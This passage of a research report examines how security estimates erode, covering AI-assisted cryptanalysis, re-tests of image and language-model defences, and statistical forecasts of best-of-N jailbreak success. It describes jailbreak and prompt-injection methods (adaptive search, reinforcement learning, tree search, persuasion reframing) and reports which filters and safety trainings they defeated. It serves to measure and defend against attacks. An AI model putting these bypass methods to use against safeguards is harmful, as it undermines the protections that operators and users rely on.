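In November, Anthropic published a quantum attack on structured lattices, which several of NIST's new standards rely on. Under the old attacks, doubling the lattice's degree n roughly doubles the security level. The new attack takes about n^(log n) steps, so going from n = 256 to n = 512 would raise the level by only about a quarter. But the Cryptography Incident Review Group's (CIRG) *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that at the sizes now in use, the attack needs far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, vastly more than the older attacks. The standards also keep n at 256 and gain strength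 by adding components, so the attack's better scaling with n does not apply directly. CIRG expects better versions of the attack soon and does not know whether they will ever threaten real systems. Anthropic found no better attacks using ordinary computers, and none of either kind against mainstream systems built on unstructured lattices, which CIRG counts as meaningful evidence in favour of those systems.

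On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies wrote that the weaknesses, which lie in the mathematics, "have always existed". The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public. The companies are withholding their methods, so nobody outside can compute the gap. As with IBM in 1974, a few organisations and a government know of attacks that others cannot include in their security estimates, but this time they have told the public that the attacks exist. Because two laboratories found weaknesses separately, it is more likely that others can too.

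### The gaps side by side

The years in the table run from the design's publication to the better attack. For seven-round AES they start from the previous record, and for LEA from its adoption as an international standard.

| Target | Estimate before | Estimate after | Gap in bits | Years | Who knew first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES | 2^56 keys | 2^47.2 chosen messages | 8.8, in unlike units | about 15 | IBM and the NSA, by 1974 |
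| MD5, forgery with chosen contents | 2^64.85 | 2^44.55 | 20.3 | 18 | Academic researchers |
| MD5, Flame's method | 2^44.55 (public attack) | 2^49.3 | none | – | Flame's makers |
| SIKE, 434-bit | 2^108 | one core-hour, about 2^43 cycles | at least 65 | 11 | Two academic teams |
| AES-128, all 10 rounds | 2^128 | 2^126.2 | 1.8 | 13 | Academic researchers |
| AES-128, 7 rounds | 2^99 | 2^89.3 to 2^91.4 | 7.6 to 9.7 | 13 | Anthropic, with AI |
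| LEA, 13 of 24 rounds | 2^86 | under an hour on a desktop | about 40 or more | 7 | Anthropic, with AI |
| HAWK-256 | 2^64 | 2^38 | 26 | 3.5 | Anthropic, with AI |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 | 42 | 3.5 | Anthropic, with AI |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 | 106 | 3.5 | Anthropic, with AI |
| ML-KEM-512, a lattice standard | far beyond reach | over 2^1000 quantum operations | none so far | 9 | Anthropic, with AI |
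| Undisclosed systems, December 2026 | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | Anthropic and OpenAI |

A single idea lowered HAWK's security by 26, 42 or 106 bits, depending on the version. It roughly halves the dimension, so the loss grows with the security level. A 30-bit margin would have covered the loss on HAWK-256 but not on the versions meant for use. No practical margin would have been enough for SIKE. A fixed margin protects against improvements like the one on AES, which make an attack faster by a constant factor.

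### Breaks are easier to remember than survivals

Most of these cases are in the table because something went wrong. The full versions of AES and SHA-3 have held up, and the Lenstra–Verheul formula for RSA keys overestimated attackers. We cannot use a list of famous breaks to work out the chance that a particular estimate will fail, because the list leaves out most of the estimates that didn't fail.

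A fairer method is to fix a group of designs in advance and count how many are broken. NIST advanced nine signature schemes in May 2026, and one of them had been broken eleven weeks later. Nine schemes are too few to estimate a rate precisely, so the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3% to 48%. The schemes also didn't all face the same effort, so interpreting the eight survivors requires knowing how hard people tried to break each one. CIRG has asked AI laboratories for this kind of information, including what they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort went into each.

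Some announced breaks turn out to be mistakes. In June 2026, a month before Anthropic's result, four researchers published an attack that would have broken HAWK completely if some plausible assumptions held. Saarinen (2026), in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, tested it over two days with help from two AI models. The attack succeeded in 17 of 2,467 tries on a toy version of size 8 and in none of 51 at size 16. One of the assumptions was wrong, and the number of tries needed grows far too fast for the attack to work at real sizes. In August, a quantum attack on a problem related to lattices failed in much the same way.

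Secrecy biases the record in the other direction. A table like this one from 1985 would have omitted differential cryptanalysis, which was still secret. Every figure in the gap column is also a minimum, because it compares an old estimate with the best attack known now, not the best attack possible.

### Structure, attention and new analysts

Matthew Green, who writes the blog Cryptography Engineering, expects symmetric ciphers like AES, in which both sides share the same key, to withstand AI better than public-key systems will. He describes these ciphers as deliberately messy, so extra intelligence may not help much in untangling them. A public-key system needs a mathematical problem with a trapdoor, which makes the problem easy for the key's owner to solve. People have found only a handful of such problems, and too few specialists have studied them to rule out better attacks. He adds that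 the HAWK attack used existing tools more thoroughly and required no new mathematics.

SIKE, HAWK and full AES fit this view well. MD5 and LEA fit it less well, since both are messy designs without a trapdoor. The attack on LEA covers only about half of its rounds, but it showed that the published estimate for that version was very wrong. How much attention a design has received seems to matter as well as its structure, and McEliece, a public-key system from 1978, also suggests this. Saarinen counts five new attacks from 2026 that exploit McEliece's structure, and most of them would take more than 2^256 steps against the standard version. But McEliece can be very weak with unusual parameters. Saarinen solved one public challenge in about six minutes on a laptop, although it was labelled as having 252 bits of security against a crude search.

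The number of years a cipher has been studied is a poor measure of the scrutiny it has received, because scrutiny also depends on who was looking. For seven-round AES, the best attack went from 2^116 steps in 2010 to 2^99 in 2013 and then stayed there for thirteen years. Extrapolating from that record in 2025 would have predicted no change. Then a language model worked on the problem for about a week and took off another eight or nine bits. In HAWK, Claude took less than 60 hours to find a flaw that two years of expert review had missed. Anthropic notes that only a year earlier, language models could not break even the most basic ciphers. An estimate based on past failures therefore needs a further allowance for changes in who is attacking, and the size of that allowance can't be inferred from those failures.

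## How fast have attacks on AI defences improved?

AI models and their safeguards keep changing, unlike published ciphers, so a change in the attack success rate could come from better attacks or from a different defence. To separate the two, researchers have to keep one defended model fixed and attack it each year with the best method known at the time. Plotting the model's remaining robustness over time gives an attack-improvement curve. Few such curves exist, and the longest in this report comes from research on image classifiers.

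### One model, four years of attacks

In 2017 Aleksander Madry and four colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits even when an attacker had altered the pixels. In *MNIST Challenge* (2017) they invited anyone to attack it. An attacker could change each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each attack was scored by the network's remaining accuracy on 10,000 test images. Submissions closed in May 2022.

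| Best attack by the end of | Accuracy left | Drop over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 89.62% | – |
| 2018 | 88.79% | 0.83 points |
| 2019 | 88.32% | 0.47 points |
| 2020 | 88.04% | 0.28 points |
| 2021 | 88.00% | 0.04 points |

(The leaderboard dates one entry February 29, 2019, a day that did not exist. The table assumes 2020, which fits the other scores.)

The best attack fooled the network on 10.4% of the images at the start and 12.0% at the end. Running an existing attack thoroughly mattered more than inventing a new one. On the first day, an attack that took a single step fooled the network on 3.6% of the images, while one that took 100 steps from each of 50 starting points fooled it on 10.4%. That difference is about four times the gain from everything submitted in the next four years.

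Access to a network's weights (the numbers it learned in training) also mattered more than new attack methods. Until October 2017 the organisers kept the first network's weights secret, and the best attack left it 92.76% accurate. For a second network, which classified small colour photographs, *CIFAR10 Challenge* (2017) lists 63.39% accuracy under the best attack without the weights and 47.04% under the best initial attack with them. New attacks had lowered the latter figure to 44.71% by August 2018.

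### Image defences that failed, 2018 to 2020

Both networks used one of the few image defences that survived independent testing. Most others failed, and researchers later repeated much of this history with language models.

The standard attack on an image classifier calculates gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would affect the network's error, then moves the pixels in the direction that increases the error, and repeats. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading conference, all presented as able to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven depended on making the gradients useless, for example by adding randomness or a processing step that has no gradient. This makes the standard attack fail, but altered images that would fool the network still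 exist. To find them, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner replaced the steps that lacked gradients with smooth approximations and averaged over the randomness. They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly in February 2018, before the conference took place.

The other two defences did not hide their gradients. One was Madry's adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images that the developer keeps generating during training. It kept 47% accuracy under attack, which was consistent with the original paper's claims.

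Researchers then began to test their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed or tuned against a particular defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues got round all 13 of the recent defences they chose, using only techniques that others had already published.

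One of the 13 defences, k-Winners Take All, keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of the network, so tiny changes to the image change the output abruptly. Its designers reported 50.0% accuracy under attacks of 20 to 40 steps. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points near each image, took 100 steps, and reduced accuracy to 0.16%. The designers had combined k-Winners Take All with adversarial training, and the combination did much worse than adversarial training alone.

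Another of the 13, The Odds Are Odd, adds noise to an image and raises an alarm if the network's scores shift too much. Its designers reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks. The re-test used altered images whose internal scores resembled those of an ordinary picture, and the defence detected none of them.

| Defence | First evaluation | Re-evaluation | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All | 50.0% accuracy | 0.16% | a year or less |
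| The Odds Are Odd | 71.4% of attacks detected | 0% | a year or less |
| Adversarial training, digits | 89.62% accuracy | 88.00% | nearly 4 years |
| Adversarial training, photographs | 47.04% accuracy | 44.71% | 8 months |

The time before a defence is broken is a poor measure of how hard it was to break. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020) documents an attack on another published defence keystroke by keystroke. The attack took two and a half hours from the first look at the code, a duration the paper describes as not unusual.

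### Did the gains shrink once tests were standardised?

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks into a package called AutoAttack, which needs no adjustment for each new defence. They ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases the accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10%.

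Part of the improvement came from correcting faults in the usual attack. The best version of that attack reduced average accuracy across 43 models to 54.84%. Croce and Hein lowered this to 50.47% by changing the quantity that the attack maximises, and then to 48.53% by setting the step sizes automatically.

AutoAttack then became the standard test for RobustBench, a public leaderboard of more than 120 models. The leaderboard's top score reflects progress in both defences and attacks, since it rises when somebody trains a better model and falls when somebody finds a better attack. RobustBench also records the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved against each model. If that figure is below the AutoAttack score, later attackers have improved on the standard test. The two figures are identical for the models ranked 35th to 40th in *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website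 that reproduces part of the leaderboard.

Together with the flattening curve for the digit network, this suggests that gains shrank after testing improved, at least for one type of defence. Five of those six models have adversarial training in their titles, and adversarial training had already survived the earlier re-tests. It is also possible that nobody submitted a stronger attack on them. The scores cover only small changes in pixel values. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that adversarial training still holds up in tests, but its protection does not extend to other kinds of change and it scales poorly to large models.

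### Twelve defences for language models

When researchers turned to language models, many went back to testing defences against fixed lists of old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 of these defences. For most of them, the reported attack success rate had been near zero. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks and others prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in an email or web page that an AI assistant reads while working for someone else.

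They used four families of attack and chose, for each defence, those they thought most likely to work:

- Gradient methods, adapted from image attacks, which they found unreliable on text.
- Reinforcement learning, in which an attacking model proposes an input, sees the result and a score, and is trained on what worked.
- Search, in which a language model keeps rewriting the most promising earlier attempts, for up to 800 queries.
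- People, more than 500 of whom entered an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

The search results are the easiest to compare, because each defence was tested on the same 80 prompt-injection scenarios with the same underlying models. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the attack succeeded. The fixed attack is a standard template that comes with the benchmark.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
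|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed template attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. Testing a defence on that model with only this attack would have given a perfect score regardless of whether the defence worked. On Gemini, PIGuard and MELON also looked perfect against the template. PIGuard, a filter for suspicious text, did best against the search, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the assistant completed from 74% to 39%.

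The remaining defences did no better. Attacks on MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, had a published success rate of 2%, but the search reached 96%. Reinforcement learning succeeded on 98% of harmful requests against RPO, a protective prompt, and on 100% against Circuit Breakers, a form of safety training. It also succeeded in every case tried against StruQ, another trained model, and Data Sentinel, a detector that relies on a secret word. MetaSecAlign was about three months old when these attacks were tested, and StruQ was about 20 months old.

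The MELON defence runs the assistant a second time with a different, hidden task and checks whether the assistant takes the same actions both times. It depends on the attacker not knowing how it works. Against one model, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios with no knowledge of the defence and in 95% with full knowledge, so secrecy gave some protection but not much.

The human contestants beat all 40 of their challenges. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. The best single contestant managed 75%. The comparison favours the people, since up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the program had one run. Even so, a developer who relied on the search program alone would have recorded nine of the 29 scenarios as safe.

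### Attacks devised by AI systems

The search program already used a language model to generate its attacks, but Nasr and colleagues did not notice any strategy new to the literature. The model combined known disguises and adjusted them to the target.

Later work used stronger attackers. *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li presented at ICML 2026, tested three leading models as attackers against three others in 21 scenarios. The attackers succeeded in 0 to 1% of cases when only their first message counted, and in 8.3 to 19.0%, depending on the defender, when they could read the replies and try again for up to 15 rounds.

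More tries alone could account for part of that rise. An attack that succeeds on 1% of tries would succeed at least once in 15 independent tries about 14% of the time, even if the attacker learned nothing along the way. Isolating the benefit of adapting would also require testing an attacker who sends 15 messages without seeing the replies.

Pooling the three attacking models uncovered up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one found alone. A red team that uses a single AI attacker could therefore miss more than half of what three would find. The attacks also had little in common with those in existing benchmarks, scoring 0.02 to 0.14 on a similarity measure with a maximum of 1. Their wording was therefore new, but this is weaker evidence of invention than a new method would be.

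The benchmark does not include human experts, so it does not measure the gain over attacks made by people. The UK AI Security Institute's Boundary Point Jailbreaking also runs automatically, but people designed the method. The 2025 contest is still the best direct comparison, and people won it. Claude's results on HAWK and AES are a reason not to assume that people would win again.

### Are newer models harder to break?

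Davies reported that the time the UK AI Security Institute took to jailbreak a model rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours (5.4 bits). This rise measures how much harder the newer safeguards were for the institute's experts, not how fast attacks improve, because the experts attacked each model only with the methods of its time.

Let T(old, then) be the time that the experts needed for the older model at the time, and T(new, now) the time they need for the newer one today. The ratio splits into two parts:

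T(new, now) / T(old, then) = [T(new, now) / T(old, now)] × [T(old, now) / T(old, then)].

The first factor is how much the safeguards have improved, measured against today's attackers. The second is how much the attackers have changed, measured on a frozen model, and it gives one step of an attack-improvement curve. The published times don't include T(old, now), the time today's experts would need to break the older model, so the two factors can't be separated. If today's experts could break it in 5 minutes, the attackers would have gained 1 bit and the safeguards 6.4 bits. If they still needed 10 minutes, the safeguards would have gained 5.4 bits and the attackers nothing. Forecasting how long the newer model will keep taking 7 hours to break requires knowing the attackers' gain. Expert hours are also a poor guide to the cost of an attack once somebody has automated it.

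Newer models are not always harder to break. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked three Claude models with 7,826 harmful requests, starting with Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 and adding Fable 5.1 some months later. Franco used two methods on all three models. In tree search, an attacking model tries several rewrites of a request, reads the replies and develops the best ones. In persuasion, the attacking model reframes the request once, without feedback. An attack counted as successful if at least four of five AI judges considered the answer harmful.

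| Share of requests on which the attack worked | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Both methods pooled | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| Tree search, counting only attempts the model answered | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion, counting only attempts the model answered | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Fable 5 resisted attacks better than Opus 4.8, but Fable 5.1 resisted them worse than either. Fable 5's advantage under tree search came mostly from giving no answer. It replied to 56% of all attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. This still supports a safety claim, because an attacker gets no help without an answer, but a developer who later made the model less reluctant to answer could lose that protection. Although Fable 5.1 was less robust overall, under tree search it was about half as likely as Fable 5 to fail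 on requests involving harm to children.

Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, so part of the rise from 2.7% to 8.2% may be due to a stronger attacker. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would test this, and it is the same missing measurement as T(old, now). Franco notes that nobody has done this and considers the direction of the change better established than its size. The ranking of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 also depends on how many judges' votes are required, and it reverses if one or two are enough.

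### When success rates can be compared

In Anthropic's test, attacks succeeded more than ten times as often against Opus 4.8 as against Fable 5. In Franco's pooled results, they succeeded about twice as often. Both findings could be right, since Anthropic's attacker had far more turns.

Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions that together are enough to make a comparison of attack success rates meaningful. The first is that the rates must estimate comparable quantities, with the same kind of goal, the same attacker resources and the same way of counting. They liken breaking this condition to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another. In one published comparison, a new jailbreak method had a success rate of 89% and an older one 31%. But the researchers allowed the new method 392 responses per request, from which a scoring program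 picked the most promising, and allowed the older method one.

Second, each rate must be an accurate measurement of what it is supposed to estimate, and errors by the judge can spoil this. If a is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

(share of real successes the judge accepts) × a + (share of failures the judge accepts) × (1 − a).

Suppose attacks on two systems succeed half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of the answers from each correctly. If it counts 76% of the real successes and 16% of the failures on system A as successes, the measured success rate is 46%. If it counts 90% of the real successes and 30% of the failures on system B as successes, the measured rate is 60%, which makes system B look less safe even though the two are equally safe.

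Counting failed attacks as successes matters most when the true success rate is low, as it is for well-defended systems. If 1% of attacks succeed, a judge that marks 90% of successes and 2% of failures as successful will produce a measured success rate of 2.9%, and about two thirds of the jailbreaks it counts will not be real.

Rates from human contests are especially hard to compare. In the 2025 contest, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against one Gemini model without a defence, and 23.8% succeeded with the PromptGuard filter in place. These rates don't show that the filter made the model easier to attack, because contestants varied in skill, chose how often to submit, and reused attacks that had already worked.

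### A correction factor and its limits

If these re-tests were used to correct other published results, the correction could be applied to the odds of success (the success rate divided by the failure rate), because multiplying the success rate itself can give results above 100%. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from a claimed 2% to 96% in the re-test, which is 48 times as high, and multiplying a claimed 5% by 48 would give 240%. In odds, the claim is 0.02/0.98 = 0.0204 and the re-test is 0.96/0.04 = 24, so the correction factor is 24/0.0204, or about 1,180.

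Fable 5 had an attack success rate of 5.0% under tree search, or odds of 0.053. Applying this correction raises the odds to about 62 and the success rate to 98%. The correction from the digit network is much smaller. Attack success there rose from 10.4% to 12.0% over four years, a factor of 1.18 in the odds, which would raise Fable 5's rate only to 5.9%.

The large factor counts the move from fixed to adaptive attacks twice. Most of MetaSecAlign's jump came from that move, and tree search is already adaptive. Franco also ran fixed disguises, such as codes and role-play scripts, against Fable 5, six per request, and only 17 of the 46,956 attempts worked. The success rate per request was therefore at most 0.22%, which assumes all 17 were on different requests, so the move to tree search had already multiplied the odds of success by at least 24.

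The small factor is probably too low. It comes from a problem with precise rules, full access to the network, and attacks that work well and take little compute. No automated attack on language models is that good yet, and Franco's tree search went only three steps deep, without a human expert. An adaptive test by the developer doesn't guarantee a small correction either. Nearly all of the 13 defences that Tramèr's group broke had already been tested this way, and k-Winners Take All still needed a correction factor of 624.

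Published defences are also a poor sample of deployed systems. Researchers choose which defences to re-test partly because they are well known or illustrate a particular weakness, and many are single measures without the account bans, monitoring and retraining that a company can add. A developer can get a more relevant estimate of how fast attacks improve by keeping a frozen copy of each system it releases, including its safeguards, and having every later red team spend a few days attacking the old system as well as the new one.

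## Can a few hundred attempts predict the effect of millions?

Part of the gap comes from the number of attempts alone. An attacker who uses the red team's method more times can succeed on requests that the red team recorded as safe. A red team can usually make only a few hundred attempts per request. Attackers with automated tools can make many thousands, and users send the leading models billions of messages a day. Several research groups have therefore looked for ways to use the results of a small number of attempts to forecast the success rate after a very large number.

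### One request and many requests

If each try at a request has an independent chance p of working, k tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

The chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, every further 100 attempts cut the chance that all fail to about 37% of its previous value.

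But a test covers many requests, some much harder than others. Suppose p is 0.01 for half of the requests and 0.0001 for the other half. The last column gives the forecast of a tester who knows only the average success rate per try, 0.5%, and uses it as p for every request.

| Tries per request | Success, easy half | Success, hard half | Average | Forecast with one common p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
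| 1 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% | 32% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 10% | 55% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 63% | 82% | 100% |

The forecast goes wrong because the easy requests drop out. After 1,000 tries the attacker has broken nearly all the easy ones, and the average chance per try on the remaining requests is only a fiftieth of what it was at the start. The tester would expect 90% success after about 450 tries, but it takes about 16,000. Assuming that every request has the same p overstates the attacker's success whenever p varies.

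Estimating p from each request's own record has the opposite effect. After 100 tries, 99% of the hard requests have had no successes. A tester who uses the observed rate as p will forecast zero for these requests, however many tries the attacker makes. In this example, the forecast for 10,000 tries would be 32% instead of 82%.

### How exponentials add up to a power law

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, attacked the leading models of the time with up to 10,000 random variations of each of 159 harmful requests. At least one variation worked for 89% of the requests on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For most models, the share of requests broken after k tries, ASR(k), followed the curve

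−ln ASR(k) = a × k^(−b).

When ASR(k) is close to 1, the left side is nearly equal to the share of requests that remain unbroken, so that share falls as a power of k, which is much slower than an exponential. With b = 0.3, ten times as many tries only halve it. Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 1,000 tries and used it to forecast the result at 10,000. The forecasts were off by 4.6 percentage points on average and were consistently too low for the models that were easiest to break.

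A power law is a surprising result, since the formula for a single request gives an exponential. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, went back to the same data and confirmed that each request does follow an exponential. The average follows a power law because it combines many exponentials of different speeds. As k grows, the fast ones disappear and the average depends more and more on requests with a very small p. If the density of requests near p = 0 is C × p^(b−1), the unbroken share is

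∫ (1 − p)^k × C × p^(b−1) dp ≈ C × Γ(b) × k^(−b),

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is just a constant once b is fixed. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions, so a true power law requires a tail of hard requests with this shape. One model, Llama 3 8B, broke faster than any power law. The attack had succeeded on every request within the budget, which means that the model had no such tail.

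### Forecasting the most successful wording

An attacker who wants one particular answer needs only the wording that works best. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how high p is for the best of n differently worded queries, using a much smaller sample:

1. Measure p for each query in the sample, and convert it to a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
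2. Take the ten highest scores and, for each, the share S(ψ) of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, implies for many distributions that ln S(ψ) is close to a straight line, aψ + b, at the top end.
3. Fit the line and extend it to the share 1/n, which gives the score ψ_n = −(ln n + b)/a.
4. Convert the score back to a probability, exp(−exp(−ψ_n)).

Suppose the best 1% of queries have a p of at least 10^−6 and the best 0.1% have at least 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and if ψ follows a straight line, it shrinks by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. It is then 2.67 for the best query in 10,000 and 1.78 for the best in 100,000, which is a success rate of about 1.7% per try. A sample of 1,000 queries can therefore point to a serious weakness at a larger scale, even if its best query works only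 once in 10,000 tries.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful output, which they could calculate directly from the model. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, and 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the straight-line fit. Other tests in the paper increase the number of queries by up to three orders of magnitude.

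### Forecasting the hardest requests

For an attacker who needs answers to many different questions, as a universal jailbreak would provide, the hardest requests matter most. They lie at the other end of the distribution. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that p varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. They make n tries at each request, count the successes, and choose the α and β that make those counts most likely. For large N, the Beta distribution gives

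ASR(N) ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α).

This is a power law with exponent α. Their preferred version replaces the constant in brackets with the measured result at n tries:

ASR(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) × (n/N)^α.

If 100 tries succeed on 60% of the requests and α is 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 tries is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.3, or 80%. Reaching 95% would take about 102,000 tries. The success rate rises more slowly when α is smaller, although one remark in the paper states the reverse.

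Feng and colleagues tried three attack methods on two models with two automatic judges, using the same 159 requests as Hughes and colleagues. Their forecasts from 100 tries to 1,000 had a mean absolute error of 1.66 percentage points, and the worst of the twelve was off by about 6 points. The baseline, which takes each request's observed rate as its p, had a mean error of 12.04 points because it predicts that any request with no observed success will never succeed. The study also found that the ranking of attacks depends on the number of tries, so the best known attack at one budget may not be the best at another. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random text variations did worse than a trained attacking model on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

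Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, also recommend a Beta fit and explain why extending a straight line from the early part of the curve is risky. The unbroken share may be the sum of two power laws, and the one that eventually dominates may be too small to notice at first. Suppose the share is 0.99/k + 0.01/k^0.1 after k tries. After ten tries it is 10.7%, nearly all from the first term. A line through the values at one and ten tries would predict that 0.00015% remain unbroken after a million, but the second term leaves 0.25%, about 1,700 times as many.

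Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, rejects the fixed exponent. His model comes from the physics of glasses, in which particles escape from traps by crossing energy barriers. Each request has a barrier E, each try succeeds with a probability p of about e^(−E), and E follows a normal distribution across requests. That makes p log-normal, so requests with an extremely small p are rarer than under a Beta distribution. (The simpler method that Jones and colleagues tested instead makes −ln p log-normal.) The curve resembles a power law over any short stretch, but its exponent keeps rising as the number of tries grows. In Biroli's data, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two tries to more than 2 between 100 and 1,000 tries.

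He fitted the statistical model to at most 100 variations of each of 400 requests and compared its forecasts with a separate run of 10,000. On two Qwen models, its forecasts of the share of requests still unbroken were typically off by a factor of 1.2. The Beta fit was off by a factor of 1.7 on one model and 1.9 on the other. Both Qwen models are small and open, and most of the tests added random noise to the model's internal representation of the request, which requires a copy of the model.

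Other researchers had reported that the power law eventually gives way to an exponential. Biroli attributes this to the size of the test set. Once the attack has broken all but the hardest of 400 requests, the curve depends only on that request, and the curve for a single request is exponential. A larger set would contain harder requests and delay the change. Forecasts for a million tries therefore depend on requests so hard that a set of a few hundred may not include any.

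| Forecast | Quantity | Range tested | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues, power law | Share of requests broken | 1,000 tries to 10,000 | 4.6 points |
| Jones and colleagues, extreme values | Success rate of the best query | 100–1,000 queries to 10,000–90,000 | a factor of about 50 |
| Feng and colleagues, Beta | Share of requests broken | 100 tries to 1,000 | 1.66 points |
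| Biroli, log-normal | Share of requests unbroken | 100 tries to 10,000 | a factor of about 1.2 |

None of these tests reaches a million tries.

### How much depends on the tail

Three assumptions about the hardest requests can lead to nearly the same predictions at the scale of a test but very different ones beyond it. In the table, the Beta distribution has α = 0.3 and β = 5.1. The log-normal has a median p of 1.2% and a standard deviation of 2.5 in ln p. In the last row, 40% of the requests never break, and the rest have a p of 6.3%.

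| Assumption | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries | 1 million tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta | 6% | 29% | 60% | 80% | 90% | 97.5% |
| Log-normal | 10% | 29% | 60% | 87% | 97.5% | 99.99% |
| Some requests never break | 4% | 29% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The Beta distribution predicts that 2.5% of the requests will remain unbroken after a million tries, while the log-normal predicts about 0.01%. This more than 200-fold difference matters to a developer who wants to know whether any request is safe from a persistent attacker.

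Here the results for a single try would help to tell the three apart. But Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that even the complete results of n tries per request generally can't determine the success rate for more than n tries. If p is a request's chance of success on each try, the counts reveal only the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^n across requests, and many distributions share those averages. With one try per request, a tester learns only the average of p. An average of 0.5% could mean that every request has a p of 0.5%, or that 0.5% of the requests always work and the others never do. After 10,000 tries per request, the success rate would be essentially 100% in the first case and still 0.5% in the second. The tester could distinguish these cases by making more tries at each request, but not by testing more requests.

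Singh and Singh examined how wide the range is in practice, using published results in which Llama 3 models tried mathematics and programming problems 10,000 times each. A solved problem stands in for a request on which a jailbreak succeeds. For the larger model on one set of mathematics problems, someone who knew the exact results at 16 tries could conclude only that between 0.003% and 7.6% of problems would remain unsolved after 1,000. With 64 tries, the range narrowed to between 3.1% and 3.2%. Fitting a Beta distribution worked reasonably well on three of the four data sets but understated the unsolved share on the fourth by a factor of more than 85. In a jailbreak test, the same error would exaggerate the attacker's success.

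They also give a bound that assumes nothing about the tail. If a share q of requests is unbroken after n tries, the share after k tries lies between q^(k/n) and q. With 40% unbroken after 100 tries, success at 1,000 is somewhere between 60% and 99.99%. At a million, the range is 60% to practically 100%. Any forecast narrower than that takes its precision from the assumed distribution. (The bound treats q as known exactly, and a real test also has sampling error.)

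### Measuring rare successes directly

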